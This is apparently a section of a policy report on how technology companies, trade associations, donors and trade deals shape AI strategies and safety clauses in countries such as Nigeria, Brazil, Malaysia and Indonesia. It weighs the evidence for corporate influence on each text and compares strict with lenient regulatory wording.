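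The draft contains skills programmes, data standards and a promise of "supportive" regulation, which match Google's other three recommendations. Many other advisers recommend the same things, and the draft draws on several other sources. It calls the Boston Consulting Group's model for national strategies, used together with World Economic Forum guidelines, an exceptional starting point. It also relies on PwC, McKinsey, KPMG and UNESCO, and takes its account of AI risk largely from the US government's standards institute. These matches are therefore weak evidence of Google's influence. The reference to *AI Sprinters* may not have come from the workshop either, since the draft's bibliography gives access dates in June 2024, two months later, and somebody doing desk research could have found the report online.

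Other parts of the draft would suit companies whose staff contributed to it. For example, it proposes tax breaks for data centre investors, and its contributors include two people from the operator Africa Data Centres and one from 21st Century Technologies. But a government short of computing power might well offer these tax breaks without companies asking for them.

The ministry says that the companies "supported" the workshop and that the 120 participants co-created the strategy. The documents show that companies sponsored the workshop and took part in it, but they don't show whether companies supplied any wording, so they don't support calling the companies co-authors.

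Google has since made its advice easier to adopt. *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* turns *AI Sprinters* into a ten-point list for governments, and the first point includes cloud-first policies. Google says a more practical roadmap was the most common request in its conversations about the earlier report. *A Blueprint for a New Era of African Innovation* introduces a version for African governments that Google commissioned from the consultancy Nextrade Group. These policy templates lack the ready-to-enact clauses of a model law, but they save officials work in much the same way. They are also public, so anyone who suspects that a ministry copied from them can compare the texts.

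### Google's grants and their timing

Google's money arrived in several stages, and the dates matter for any claim that it bought influence over the strategy.

In September 2024, a month after the date on the draft strategy, *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators* (Aiyegbusi and Ajala, 2024) announced a fund of 100 million naira for Nigerian AI startups. Folarin Aiyegbusi ran Google's startup work in sub-Saharan Africa. Ajala, his co-author, was an official whom the strategy credits with its modelling. Their joint announcement came out while the draft was still open for comment.

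The fund was worth about $60,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Google also offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, according to NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), the official review of the strategy's first two years. The credits could therefore be worth more than fifty times the cash. They did more for the adoption of Google's cloud than a paragraph in the strategy's introduction did, since startups that build on it may stay after the credits run out.

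A larger grant followed at the end of October. Akintaro (2024), in *FG announces another N2.8billion Google support to advance AI talent development*, reported that Google's charitable arm, Google.org, was giving 2.8 billion naira to Data Science Nigeria. A Google executive put this at about $1.7 million in Arise TV's *Nigeria Secures N2.8 Billion Google Grant to Advance AI Talent and Innovation*. Most of the planned beneficiaries were young people and teachers, but Legit.ng's *FG Announces N2.8 billion Google Support to Advance AI Talent Development* also mentions a programme to train policymakers and civil servants "in AI policymaking". Data Science Nigeria, which probably drafted the strategy, was by then receiving money from Google, some of it to teach officials how to make AI policy.

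Just Security cites a later grant, the $2.1 million that Google's *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future* announced to support the strategy. Oluka (2025) dates the announcement to 28 November 2025. The government had published the final text two months earlier, so the money can't have paid for its wording unless Google had promised it beforehand, and there is no sign that it had. The two grants from 2024 are better evidence for the critics, because they came between the draft and the final version.

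Google had a commercial reason to do all of this whatever the government wrote in its strategy. Nigeria is Africa's most populous country, and a company would want to train future customers there. Google announced $15 million for AI skills in developing countries on the same day as *AI Sprinters*.

### From the 2024 draft to the 2025 text

Between the workshop and January 2025, the government collected public feedback, held expert reviews and ran online sessions, according to the OECD policy database entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). The government launched the strategy in Lagos in April 2025, as Ozibo reported in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025), and published the text that September.

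The consultation changed little of the outline. The draft and the final text have the same five pillars, and both aim to give 70 percent of young workers AI skills and to cut unemployment by five percentage points. Both plan an ethics expert group, an independent AI regulator and a national framework for managing risk. The period covered changed from 2024–2028 to 2025–2029. The draft has 32 implementation strategies, and *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) counts 34 in the final text, so the drafters may have added two. The OECD also records a mechanism for monitoring progress, for which the draft had only a heading. The bibliography still has its access dates from June 2024.

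Small wording changes could matter more than any of these. But if companies shaped the main outline, they most likely did so at the workshop or in the four months after it, because the pillars, the targets and the proposed institutions were already in place by the time the public could comment.

The strategy is soft law, so it would not be binding even if companies had written all of it. Buza and Taha report that Nigeria has no AI statute, although bills before the National Assembly would create an AI commission and a full regulatory framework. A directive under the data-protection Act has imposed firmer duties since September 2025. Organisations that deploy AI to process personal data must test it in a low-risk setting, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough.

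The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which issued that directive, has also received company help. Data Science Nigeria trained the Commission's staff in AI governance with support from Microsoft, according to NCAIR's review. Nothing connects the training to the directive's wording, and the directive's duties are stricter than anything in the strategy, so the training is not evidence of capture. The German aid agency GIZ, UNESCO and Luminate, which are not companies, have also paid for or run AI courses for Nigerian officials or policy specialists. Still, the regulator and the pending bills are probably better places than the strategy to look for company influence on Nigerian safety requirements.

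### A confidential draft in Southeast Asia

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, consulted companies less openly than Nigeria, which publicised the workshop it invited them to. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, a confidential draft of a guide to AI ethics and governance for comment. The guide was voluntary and, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not define any category of unacceptable risk. Technology executives welcomed the approach as friendly to business.

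ASEAN's ministers published the guide in February 2024, still as a voluntary document. An expanded edition on generative AI followed in January 2025. It only recommends incident reporting and testing, which are safety requirements in other settings.

In this case, it is fairly clear that companies commented on a draft, but not what effect their comments had. The draft already took a light approach when companies received it, so their comments cannot explain that approach, though earlier conversations might. There is stronger evidence that much of the content came from Singapore. The guide's four main parts, on internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations and communication with the people affected, are the same as those of the model framework that Singapore published in 2020.

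The secrecy still matters because a consumer group that has not seen a draft can't respond to a company's comments on it, and officials with little expertise of their own then hear only the company's side. A member state with a small ministry may later use the guide as the starting point for national rules.

### Trade associations

A company that doesn't want its name on a proposal can work through an association such as ALAI, the Latin American Internet Association, whose members include Google and Meta. This also helps an understaffed ministry, which receives one submission instead of a dozen, with the members' differences already settled. But officials can't see which member wanted which clause, or which members objected.

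Journalists have tried to measure contacts of this kind. *The Invisible Hand of Big Tech*, an investigation led by the Brazilian newsroom Agência Pública and the Latin American centre CLIP, built a database of 2,977 contacts between the technology industry and public officials. The total is enough to show that such contact is routine, but it is much weaker evidence about the content of laws. A courtesy visit counts the same as a meeting that delivers a redrafted article, and countries that publish officials' diaries will seem to have more lobbying than countries that don't. A count also cannot show that any contact changed a text, which Pan African Review says happened to Brazil's AI bill.

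### Policy institutes with technology money

The Tony Blair Institute, which gave Zambia technical assistance with its AI strategy, gets much of its money from Larry Ellison, the founder of the software and cloud company Oracle. Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* reported in 2025 that Ellison had given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. The institute denies that it works for Oracle's commercial benefit.

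Ellison may fund the institute because he already agrees with it, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy would predict. If so, he has no need to give it instructions. His money still makes a government looking for free advice on AI more likely to find an adviser who favours fast adoption than one who favours caution. For a ministry, the result is similar to what instructions would produce, although no one has acted improperly and no clause in the text can be traced to Oracle.

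FMCIDE's draft also cites the institute's report on access to computing power for the finding that Nigeria lacks enough of it. Oracle sells computing power, which gives the institute's funder an interest in that finding. This is a reason to check the finding, but is not evidence that it is false. The finding is plainly correct, and Nigeria responded by planning computing centres of its own.

### Drafting with AI tools

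South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 because it contained invented references, a common fault of AI-written text. A language model can produce a plausible policy in minutes. This gives a ministry with few lawyers more help with drafting than a lobbyist could offer, without a meeting that journalists could later discover.

The false references are good evidence that someone used an AI tool without properly checking its output, but they do not show that the company behind the tool influenced the policy. It would be odd for a company seeking such influence to let its product invent sources. A more ordinary concern is that a model prompted for an AI policy will tend to reproduce the texts most common in its training data. Many of those come from rich countries, consultancies and technology firms, so a government could end up with industry's wording even if no company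 had sent it any.

False references are also easy to catch by looking them up, but a clause that is merely unsuited to the country would pass unnoticed. Using AI to draft rules is likely to spread. The Nigerian IT agency's plan for its own use of AI, published in 2025, includes a system to help draft regulations, according to NCAIR's review. Buza and Taha add that the agency wants 80 percent of its staff to use AI tools.

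### Drafting with donors and UN bodies

Rwanda and Zimbabwe relied on donors and international bodies, while Nigeria also involved multinationals. Rwanda developed its 2023 policy with GIZ and the World Economic Forum, according to Just Security. Zimbabwe launched its strategy in March 2026 with technical assistance from UNESCO, paid for by an American foundation.

Helpers of this kind may do more of the actual writing than companies do. According to FMCIDE's draft, The Future Society, a policy institute, supported three national AI strategies between 2020 and 2022. Its work included expert sessions, consultations and developing governance documents, policies and implementation plans. That sounds like at least co-drafting, whereas the Nigerian documents establish only sponsorship and participation by Google, Meta and Microsoft. Donors attract less suspicion than companies because they don't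 sell AI systems, but the two groups are not fully separate. Large companies are paying members of the World Economic Forum, for instance, and someone from its affiliated centre in Rwanda is among the 151 contributors to Nigeria's strategy.

The resulting texts are similar in tone. Rwanda's policy calls for partnership with "global players" and envisages an AI sector worth $589 million. Zimbabwe's promises "computational sovereignty" and also plans alliances with foreign technology partners, but sets no specific budget for either. Just Security argues that the language of development lets governments in Rwanda, Zimbabwe and Nigeria present dependence on foreign companies as partnership.

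That observation makes it harder to attribute the language to company drafting. If strategies written with UNESCO and GIZ are as welcoming to foreign technology firms as one written with Google's involvement, Google may not have made much difference. One explanation is that governments seeking investment write this way almost regardless of who helps them. Another is that companies had already shaped what donors and UN bodies regard as normal, in which case counting the participants in drafting would miss most of the companies' influence. Three strategies are too few to choose between these explanations.

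### Two attempts to classify influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry's influence on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

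Agenda-setting fits Nigeria's case best, because the clearest trace of Google in the country's strategy is a paragraph about what a national strategy should cover. The interviews record what experts in one rich country believe happens, but can't show how often it happens or whether it works.

A 2026 study instead classified 249 cases of influence on AI policy. Cases are firmer evidence than opinions, but the study could include only those that someone had noticed and recorded. More of these will come from countries with lobbying registers, specialist reporters and well-funded campaign groups. A shortage of cases from Malawi or Laos would therefore be weak evidence that companies have little influence there.

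Both studies also separate kinds of influence that overlap in a country with few specialists. In Washington, one organisation might write a policy paper, another train officials, a third receive a company's grant and a fourth evaluate the policy. In Nigeria, Data Science Nigeria helped to produce the strategy, trained the data-protection regulator with Microsoft's support and received Google's money to train others. Its founder then oversaw the content of NCAIR's official two-year review. Counting these as four separate cases would obscure how much depends on one organisation and how few others could have done the work.

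## Which safety clauses change

Nigeria's strategy put no binding duties on companies, so there was little in it for them to weaken. In a statute, however, a few words can decide whether a system needs testing or whether anyone outside the company learns of its failures. In two of the better-documented cases, an industry group asked Brazilian senators to delete two articles on people's rights, and Malaysia's government exempted large cloud companies from a cybersecurity law.

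### Strict and lenient wording

A law modelled on the EU's AI Act has to settle nine matters that affect safety. The wordings in this table are invented examples, and real clauses usually fall somewhere between them.

| Clause | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | "This law covers every AI system in use in the country." | "This law covers AI systems first sold after it comes into force." |
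| High-risk list | "The regulator may add any use that could seriously harm people." | "A listed system is not high-risk if its developer finds no significant risk." |
| Developer and deployer | "The developer must fix faults and give deployers its test results." | "The deployer must ensure that the system suits its purpose." |
| Testing before release | "The developer must first show that the system works in the languages and conditions of its intended use." | "The developer shall take reasonable steps to test the system." |
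| Conformity assessment | "An independent body must assess the system." | "The developer shall assess the system and keep a record." |
| Incident reporting | "Developer and deployer must report a serious failure within 24 hours of learning of it." | "The developer shall report an incident once it has established that its system caused serious harm." |
| Regulator's access to information | "The regulator may test the system and examine its records and training data." | "The developer shall provide a summary on request, except for trade secrets." |
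| Penalties | "The regulator may fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover." | "The regulator may issue a warning and, after a second breach, a fine of up to $10,000." |
| Reach over foreign firms | "This law binds anyone whose system affects people in the country." | "This law binds companies established in the country." |

**Scope.** The lenient scope clause favours companies that already have products on the market, since newcomers would have to meet duties that those companies escape. But a very broad scope can also favour large companies, because the student who uses AI to write code, whom Nyongesa worried about in Kenya, has no legal department to work out whether the law applies. Exempting small-scale uses would help the student without protecting incumbents.

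The **high-risk list** is probably the most important clause, because many of the other duties apply only to systems on it. A company that gets its product removed can avoid testing, assessment and reporting. The EU's AI Act lets developers conclude that some systems in listed fields are not high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. That is sensible for software that sorts a hospital's forms into folders, but the developer makes the first judgement, and a regulator with three employees may never review it.

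**Developer and deployer.** The developer is the firm that builds a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In countries that import most of their AI, the developer is often a multinational and the deployer a local bank, clinic or ministry. The lenient clause therefore moves responsibility from the foreign company to a local organisation that may be unable to see how the system works. Many local startups adapt somebody else's model, and a law that treats every adapter as a developer would require test results they don't have.

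**Testing.** A developer could satisfy a "reasonable steps" clause by testing a system thoroughly but only in English. Yilma and Mutung'u point out in their allAfrica article that automated content moderation performs poorly in African languages and local contexts. Testing in the relevant language would reveal this before release. It would also cost more per user in a small language community, so a clause that requires it may lead some developers to leave that language out. Whether its speakers would be worse off depends on how badly the untested system would have worked.

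**Conformity assessment.** An independent assessor has less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, but the assessment costs money. Suppose it costs $50,000. That would be a quarter of yearly revenue for a Nairobi startup with $200,000 in revenue, but a negligible expense for a company with $100 billion. A clause requiring independent assessment would then protect the public from bad systems and also protect large companies from competition. The legislature could reduce the harm to competition by subsidising assessments for small firms, or by requiring independent checks only for the most dangerous uses.

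A clause that accepts foreign certificates also looks neutral but favours multinationals, which are more likely to have an EU certificate already. Accepting these certificates saves the regulator work, but a European assessor will not have checked how the system performs in Amharic or Swahili.

**Incident reporting.** Singapore's 2025 rules for computer systems of temporary cybersecurity concern require a first report within two hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A large company has staff on duty at night who can meet a two-hour deadline, but a startup with five employees does not. The lenient wording in the table does more damage than a longer deadline would, because it lets the developer wait to report until it has established that its own system was to blame, and the developer has little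 reason to establish that quickly.

**Access to information.** A trade-secrets exception protects any company, large or small, that has information to keep from competitors, and it is legitimate up to a point. But a regulator can see that information and keep it confidential. If the exception lets the company decide what counts as a secret, the regulator gets only what the company chooses to send.

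**Penalties.** Kenya's bill sets a maximum fine worth about $38,000 for skipping a risk assessment. If the assessment cost $50,000, a company that considered only money would skip it even if it was certain to be caught. The same fine could close a startup. A fine of up to 4 percent of turnover would be at most $8,000 for the startup with $200,000 in revenue and $4 billion for the company with $100 billion. The Kenyan bill also allows a prison term, which might worry a local manager much more than an executive in California.

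**Reach.** The companies raised their objections to this clause in a dispute over data protection in Colombia. *How Big Tech's 'Invisible Hand' Reaches Latin American Regulators* (Peñarredonda, Ronderos and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 2019 and 2022 the country's consumer regulator ordered Google, Meta and TikTok to follow national rules on children's data. The companies sued, arguing that they did not process the data in Colombia, so Colombian law did not bind them. Two bills would have settled the matter by covering data collected in Colombia wherever a company processed it, but both were shelved.

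Lorenzo Villegas, a lawyer who represented Google in the lawsuit, told a congressional hearing in 2024 that such a rule would discourage foreign companies from processing data for Colombia. He did not tell legislators that Google was his client. The trade association ALAI made a similar argument in writing.

They have a point about small foreign companies, which may leave a country rather than study its laws. If small companies leave, the large ones will face less competition. The argument is weaker for Google. Viviana López of the Colombian think tank Dejusticia suggested that a multinational could apply the highest standard everywhere. Without the clause covering foreign firms, the other eight would bind mainly local companies, which would then compete under stricter rules than the multinationals.

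### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

Brazil has much more regulatory capacity than most of the states discussed here. Its lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, employs specialist consultants. *Informação Técnica*, by two of them, Carneiro and Fernandes, summarises a November 2025 seminar on the AI bill for the committee handling it. The data-protection authority barred Meta from training AI on Brazilians' data until the company excluded children's data and let users opt out. Journalists can use freedom-of-information requests to find out who met whom, so lobbying that would leave no trace in a smaller country is fairly visible in Brazil.

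Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill, and Senator Eduardo Gomes, its rapporteur, was responsible for preparing the text for a vote. The bill sets rules for AI systems according to their level of risk, which is based on their impact on people's lives and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

**The articles on rights.** The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Shortly before a visit to Brazil in September 2024, its senior vice president Courtney Lang spoke by video at a public hearing on the bill and recommended deleting two articles that listed the rights of people who use AI. She said the articles assumed that AI seriously endangers human rights at every stage of its development and use, and that this is not always true. ITI staff then met with Gomes's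 office in Brasília.

Lang was right that many uses of AI threaten nobody's rights, but a legislature can deal with that by limiting the stronger rights to high-risk systems instead of deleting the articles. Deletion would have taken away an individual's own claim. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software would have had to hope that a regulator would act. The loss would be even greater in a country with a tiny regulator, where a lawsuit may be the only means of enforcement.

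ITI's recommendation is a clear example of commenting on a draft, and it seems to have had limited success. The text that the Senate passed that December still guaranteed rights in areas such as work, safety and health, according to Brasil de Fato. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate consumer bill with some similar rights, including human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

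**Recommendation algorithms** choose which posts and videos a person sees. The Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment*, an opinion article, claims that lobbying by four companies got these algorithms removed from the high-risk list. It dates the change to 2025 and attributes it to the government, but the Senate had already passed its text on 10 December 2024.

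The change more likely happened in a Senate committee five days before that vote. Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and Brazil's national industry confederation had been resisting the bill. Government and opposition senators also disagreed about passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and counter disinformation. Gomes removed some passages so that the committee could approve the bill without a recorded vote, Brasil de Fato reported. Recommendation algorithms were plausibly part of that dispute, since they determine how far disinformation spreads.

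If the change happened then, lobbying is only part of the explanation. Opposition senators may have had their own objections to rules on disinformation, and the government needed their agreement. The companies wanted a lighter bill and probably got one, but the deal might have been much the same without them.

The Center for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also claimed some credit for the bill. According to Peñarredonda and colleagues, CIPL celebrated in its 2024 activity report that legislators had adopted several of its recommendations. If true, this would be better evidence of influence than any number of meetings, but a lobbying organisation has reason to exaggerate its success to the members who pay for it.

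Someone could check this claim in a few weeks by comparing CIPL's earlier report with the successive versions of the text. In the Senado Federal's official log, the committee's whole text is amendment 199, and senators had submitted amendments up to at least number 244 by the day of the final vote.

The Chamber's special committee held 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur was still writing his report and the two houses had to agree first (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Congress then postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached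 to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Recommendation algorithms could therefore return to the list, and the articles on rights could still disappear.

Delay suits companies that would prefer no law, but not all of industry wants that. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of a specific AI framework creates legal uncertainty for businesses.

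In Colombia, the delay has been more complete. A senator who promoted several AI bills told Peñarredonda and colleagues that a special AI commission existed "to obstruct all the projects". By September 2025, Congress had passed only one AI measure, which raised penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud but imposed no safety requirements on the companies that build the tools.

### Malaysia's exemption order

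Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 can cover the cloud services that many AI systems run on, and some of its duties resemble those in AI bills, although it is not an AI law. It applies to organisations that the authorities designate as critical to the country's information infrastructure, and to companies that sell cybersecurity services. A designated organisation must report a cybersecurity incident immediately, send details within six hours and add more within 14 days, according to ASEAN Briefing's *Malaysia’s Cyber Security Act 2024*. It must also assess its risks every year and undergo an audit every two years, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Cyber Security Act 2024 and subsidiary regulations* (2024).

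The Act came into force in August 2024. On 28 January 2025, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an order exempting certain technology companies from the entire Act, effective 1 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed Cyber Security (Exemption) Order*.

The National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) publishes the Act, several regulations and ten directives on its website, but the exemption order was not listed there in May 2026. A reader's letter in The Star, *Double standards in cybersecurity* (2025), gives the order's gazette number as P.U. (A) 47 and says it exempts nine companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That number is less certain than the exemption, which lawyers at the Malaysian firm Shearn Delamore confirm. Toh, Boo and Yee (2025) write in *TMT 2025* that the order exempts the entities it lists "from all of the provisions" of the Act.

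Aliran's *Pengecualian siber ancam keselamatan/US firms dodge cyber rules*, a statement by 22 Malaysian civil society groups, says the exempt companies do not have to report attacks or data leaks under the Act, undergo its audits or face its penalties, while local companies must comply. The groups were not neutral, since they also wanted Malaysia to stop doing business with these companies over their services to the Israeli army, but their description of the exemption matches the lawyers'.

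Two details make the order look less drastic. The legal guide publisher Chambers says cloud providers "may potentially" be designated under the Act, so the exempt companies may never have had these duties. They also still have to obey other Malaysian laws, as Said notes in *Rules in Action*. A designated bank that rents Amazon's servers must presumably still report an attack on its own systems, so the agency could learn of some cloud failures that way, though later and only from customers who noticed them.

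The exemption matters more because the government is a customer. A July 2026 letter from the national digital department, JDN (2026), extended a cloud agreement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Telekom Malaysia to June 2027. It was the third extension, granted because the finance ministry had not yet approved the next tender. According to Aliran's statement, the national telecoms company is not exempt. If so, the three foreign companies are excused from a law that can bind Telekom Malaysia, even though all four supply the government under the same agreement. The contracts may require the companies to report incidents to the government, but that wouldn't protect their other customers.

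Nobody has published evidence that the companies drafted the order or asked for it, so it fits none of the four degrees of involvement. The order also came before the tariff talks in which US technology firms reportedly won other concessions. Farlina Said, an analyst at a Malaysian policy institute, offers a more general explanation. She writes that where institutions have limited capacity, governments see platforms "not just as regulated entities, but as potential partners".

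The best argument for the order is probably that global cloud companies already undergo demanding audits elsewhere, and repeating them in Malaysia would achieve little. That would justify accepting foreign audits, but not waiving incident reports, which cost a large company almost nothing and can't be replaced by a foreign audit.

Other governments have moved towards regulating cloud companies directly. In July 2026, Britain put Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under direct oversight as critical suppliers to its financial sector, according to The Star's *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026). Singapore's legislature has passed a law imposing duties on cloud providers, but the duties were not yet in force in late 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Both countries have far more experienced regulators than most of the states discussed here.

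The prime minister could issue the order because section 61 of Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* contains a power to grant exemptions. Such a clause is easy to overlook in a bill, but it can free exempted companies from all the others. Kenya's AI Bill has a narrower version, which would let regulations set exceptions to the ban on "unacceptable" systems. A stricter exemption clause would require the minister to name the duty being waived, publish the reasons and set an end date.

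### Does more company involvement mean weaker duties?

Five binding or proposed texts show how little the record supports a simple answer.

| Text | Status | Main safety requirements | Known outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber | Rules that depend on risk level; reporting of serious incidents | ITI commented; CIPL says legislators adopted its recommendations |
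| Ethiopia, draft AI law | Before the legislature | Ban on the riskiest systems; requirements for others | EU approach adopted; no company role known |
| Kenya, AI Bill | In the Senate; committee recommends shelving it | Risk and human-rights assessment before a high-risk system is supplied or used | EU approach adopted; no company role known |
| Malaysia, Cyber Security Act | In force, with named companies exempt | Incident reports, yearly risk assessment, audits | No company role known in the Act or the order |
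| Nigeria, data-protection directive | In force | Testing in a low-risk setting, monitoring, withdrawal if risks stay too high | Microsoft supported AI training for the regulator's staff |

If anything, duties were stronger where companies were known to be more involved. Brazil's bill attracted the most documented lobbying and still contains rights and incident reporting. Nigeria's directive is fairly strict even though a company helped to train the regulator. Malaysia's order removed every duty under the Act for the cloud companies it lists, with no known company role.

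Including soft law adds little support for the theory, because strategies and voluntary guides are non-binding whoever writes them. Companies took part in writing Nigeria's AI strategy and commented privately on the ASEAN guide, and neither text is binding. That fits the theory, but it mostly reflects the type of document rather than the companies' involvement.

Even a perfect pattern would mean little with so few texts. Suppose a researcher had six laws, three weak and three strict, and found that companies had helped with exactly the three weak ones. There are 20 ways to choose three laws out of six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. If it turned out that companies had helped with only two of the weak laws and none of the strict ones, chance would produce that pattern three times in 15, or one in five. A single leaked letter could change whether Malaysia's order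 counts as a text that companies helped with.

More cases would reduce the role of chance but would not solve the other problems. Companies have most reason to lobby where a strict law is likely to pass, so lobbying could appear to go with strict laws even if it weakened every one of them. A government eager for data centres may both invite companies to help and choose lenient rules, which it might have chosen without their help. Company involvement is also easier to see in Brazil than in Ethiopia, so "no company role known" in the table could mean that companies stayed away or that nobody looked.

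Comparing successive drafts of a single bill avoids most of these problems, because the country and its politics stay roughly the same. If a duty disappears between two drafts, and a company asked for its removal in a dated submission between them, that is good evidence of influence, although others may have asked for the same thing. Brazil's numbered amendments make such a study possible. The method works less well where a ministry publishes only its final text, and it can't detect a duty that officials left out of the first draft because they expected companies to object.

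## Trade terms and investment as limits on what can be written

A company can shape a rule without sending anyone a draft or attending a workshop. If a government has promised a trading partner not to adopt a certain kind of rule, its officials have a reason to leave that rule out from the start. They may also leave a rule out because they hope to attract a new data centre. The four degrees of involvement don't cover this kind of influence, because they all concern work on the text itself.

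### From a list of barriers to a tariff deal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a US trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Every year it sends the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, a list of foreign rules it considers trade barriers. *How the US government used tariff deals to weaken Big Tech regulation* (Rudnitzki, Padipta and colleagues) traces these lists through the tariff negotiations of 2025.

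The October 2024 list had 395 measures in 54 countries. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, CCIA asked for a "firm response" to measures in 23 of those countries. It suggested using trade agreements, or investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US impose tariffs in response to other countries' trade practices. Brazil's AI bill was one of its priorities.

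The Trump administration then announced high tariffs and offered lower ones to countries that made concessions. Indonesia promised in a July 2025 framework to address barriers to digital trade, and its tariff rate was to fall from 32 to 19 percent. By the end of the year, at least ten countries had accepted digital clauses in deals or frameworks.

CCIA's next list, in October 2025, had 516 measures in 61 countries, a 31 percent increase. The increase is poor evidence that governments had become stricter, because CCIA decides what counts as a barrier. It counted Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, for example.

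By August 2026 the US had signed ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, according to CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). CCIA hopes later negotiations will use them as a template. Much of the wording already repeats across the agreements, as it would across laws based on the same model law.

### What the clauses could block

The agreements with Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia and Argentina have similar digital clauses, but the exceptions differ.

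| Subject | Indonesia | Malaysia | Cambodia | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures that discriminate against US digital services | Banned | Banned, with a footnote on the right to regulate | Banned | Banned |
| Access to source code as a condition of doing business | Banned, except in government purchasing | Banned, except in government purchasing, critical infrastructure and financial supervision | Banned, with no exception for government purchasing | Banned, except in government purchasing |
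| Access to source code for a specific investigation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Extra conformity assessment for US goods that meet US or international standards | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Personal data sent to the US | US recognised as giving adequate protection | Transfers allowed "with appropriate protections" | Free transfer "across trusted borders" | US recognised as giving adequate protection |

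The digital sections of the Indonesian and Malaysian agreements do not mention AI, so their effect on AI safety requirements depends on interpretation.

**Discrimination.** If Indonesia required independent testing only from AI developers with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, most of the companies covered would be American. Burcu Kilic of the Canadian think tank CIGI told Rudnitzki and colleagues that a law on search engines would in practice apply only to American companies, so the US could call it discriminatory. On that reading, a ministry could not easily exempt its startups from an expensive duty. It would have to impose the duty on every company, drop it, or risk a trade dispute.

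Public Citizen, an American consumer watchdog, expects the clause on digital services to stop Indonesia from adopting a wide range of rules, including AI regulation. The clause's wording is less restrictive than that. The agreement's clause on digital taxes bans discrimination "in law or in fact", but the clause on digital services omits those words. Indonesia could therefore argue that a rule is acceptable if it treats companies alike on paper, even if it burdens some more than others in practice.

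Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* objects that Indonesian authorities can no longer review algorithms and source code as a condition of market access. The agreement does bar such reviews, but its exception is fairly wide. WTI's *Indonesia* (2026), the copy of the agreement in the World Trade Institute's treaty database, shows that a regulator may still demand code for a specific "investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A regulator could try to classify a pre-release test as an examination of one product.

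For AI, the larger problem may be that the ban covers "other proprietary knowledge" while the exception covers only source code and the algorithms in it. A modern AI system's behaviour depends mostly on its training data and the numerical weights that training produces. A law that made companies hand these over before release would probably break the agreement, but one that let officials test the system as a customer would use it probably would not.

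The conformity assessment clause covers goods, so it probably would not apply to a chatbot or a credit-scoring service that a company runs from abroad, but it does apply to AI inside a physical product. Indonesia must accept the US Food and Drug Administration's approval as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesian requirements. Indonesia could not insist on first testing an approved AI scanner on Indonesian patients. This is called reliance, where one regulator uses another's assessment in place of its own. Like accepting a European certificate, it saves the regulator work but leaves local performance unchecked. CCIA describes the standards clauses as particularly relevant to "AI-enabled technologies".

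None of these clauses would stop a country from requiring incident reports or a human who can override the system, as long as the requirement applied equally to everyone.

The agreements also require what negotiators call good regulatory practice, which means governments must publish proposed regulations and let "interested persons, domestic and foreign" comment on them. This would help local consumer groups too, because a ministry could no longer show a draft only to companies, as ASEAN did with its AI guide. But a ministry with three lawyers may struggle to analyse a large company's comments or write the regulatory impact analyses that the agreements encourage, and may accept help with both. Bangladesh went further and promised that the US private sector's views on its data-protection ordinance would be "duly considered".

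### Who decides what counts as discrimination

Malaysia obtained a footnote to its clause on discrimination: "For greater certainty, Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest." Rudnitzki and colleagues report that the version on the White House website omits the footnote, but it appears in CCIA's map and in the American Presidency Project's archived copy, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The agreement makes footnotes an integral part of the text.

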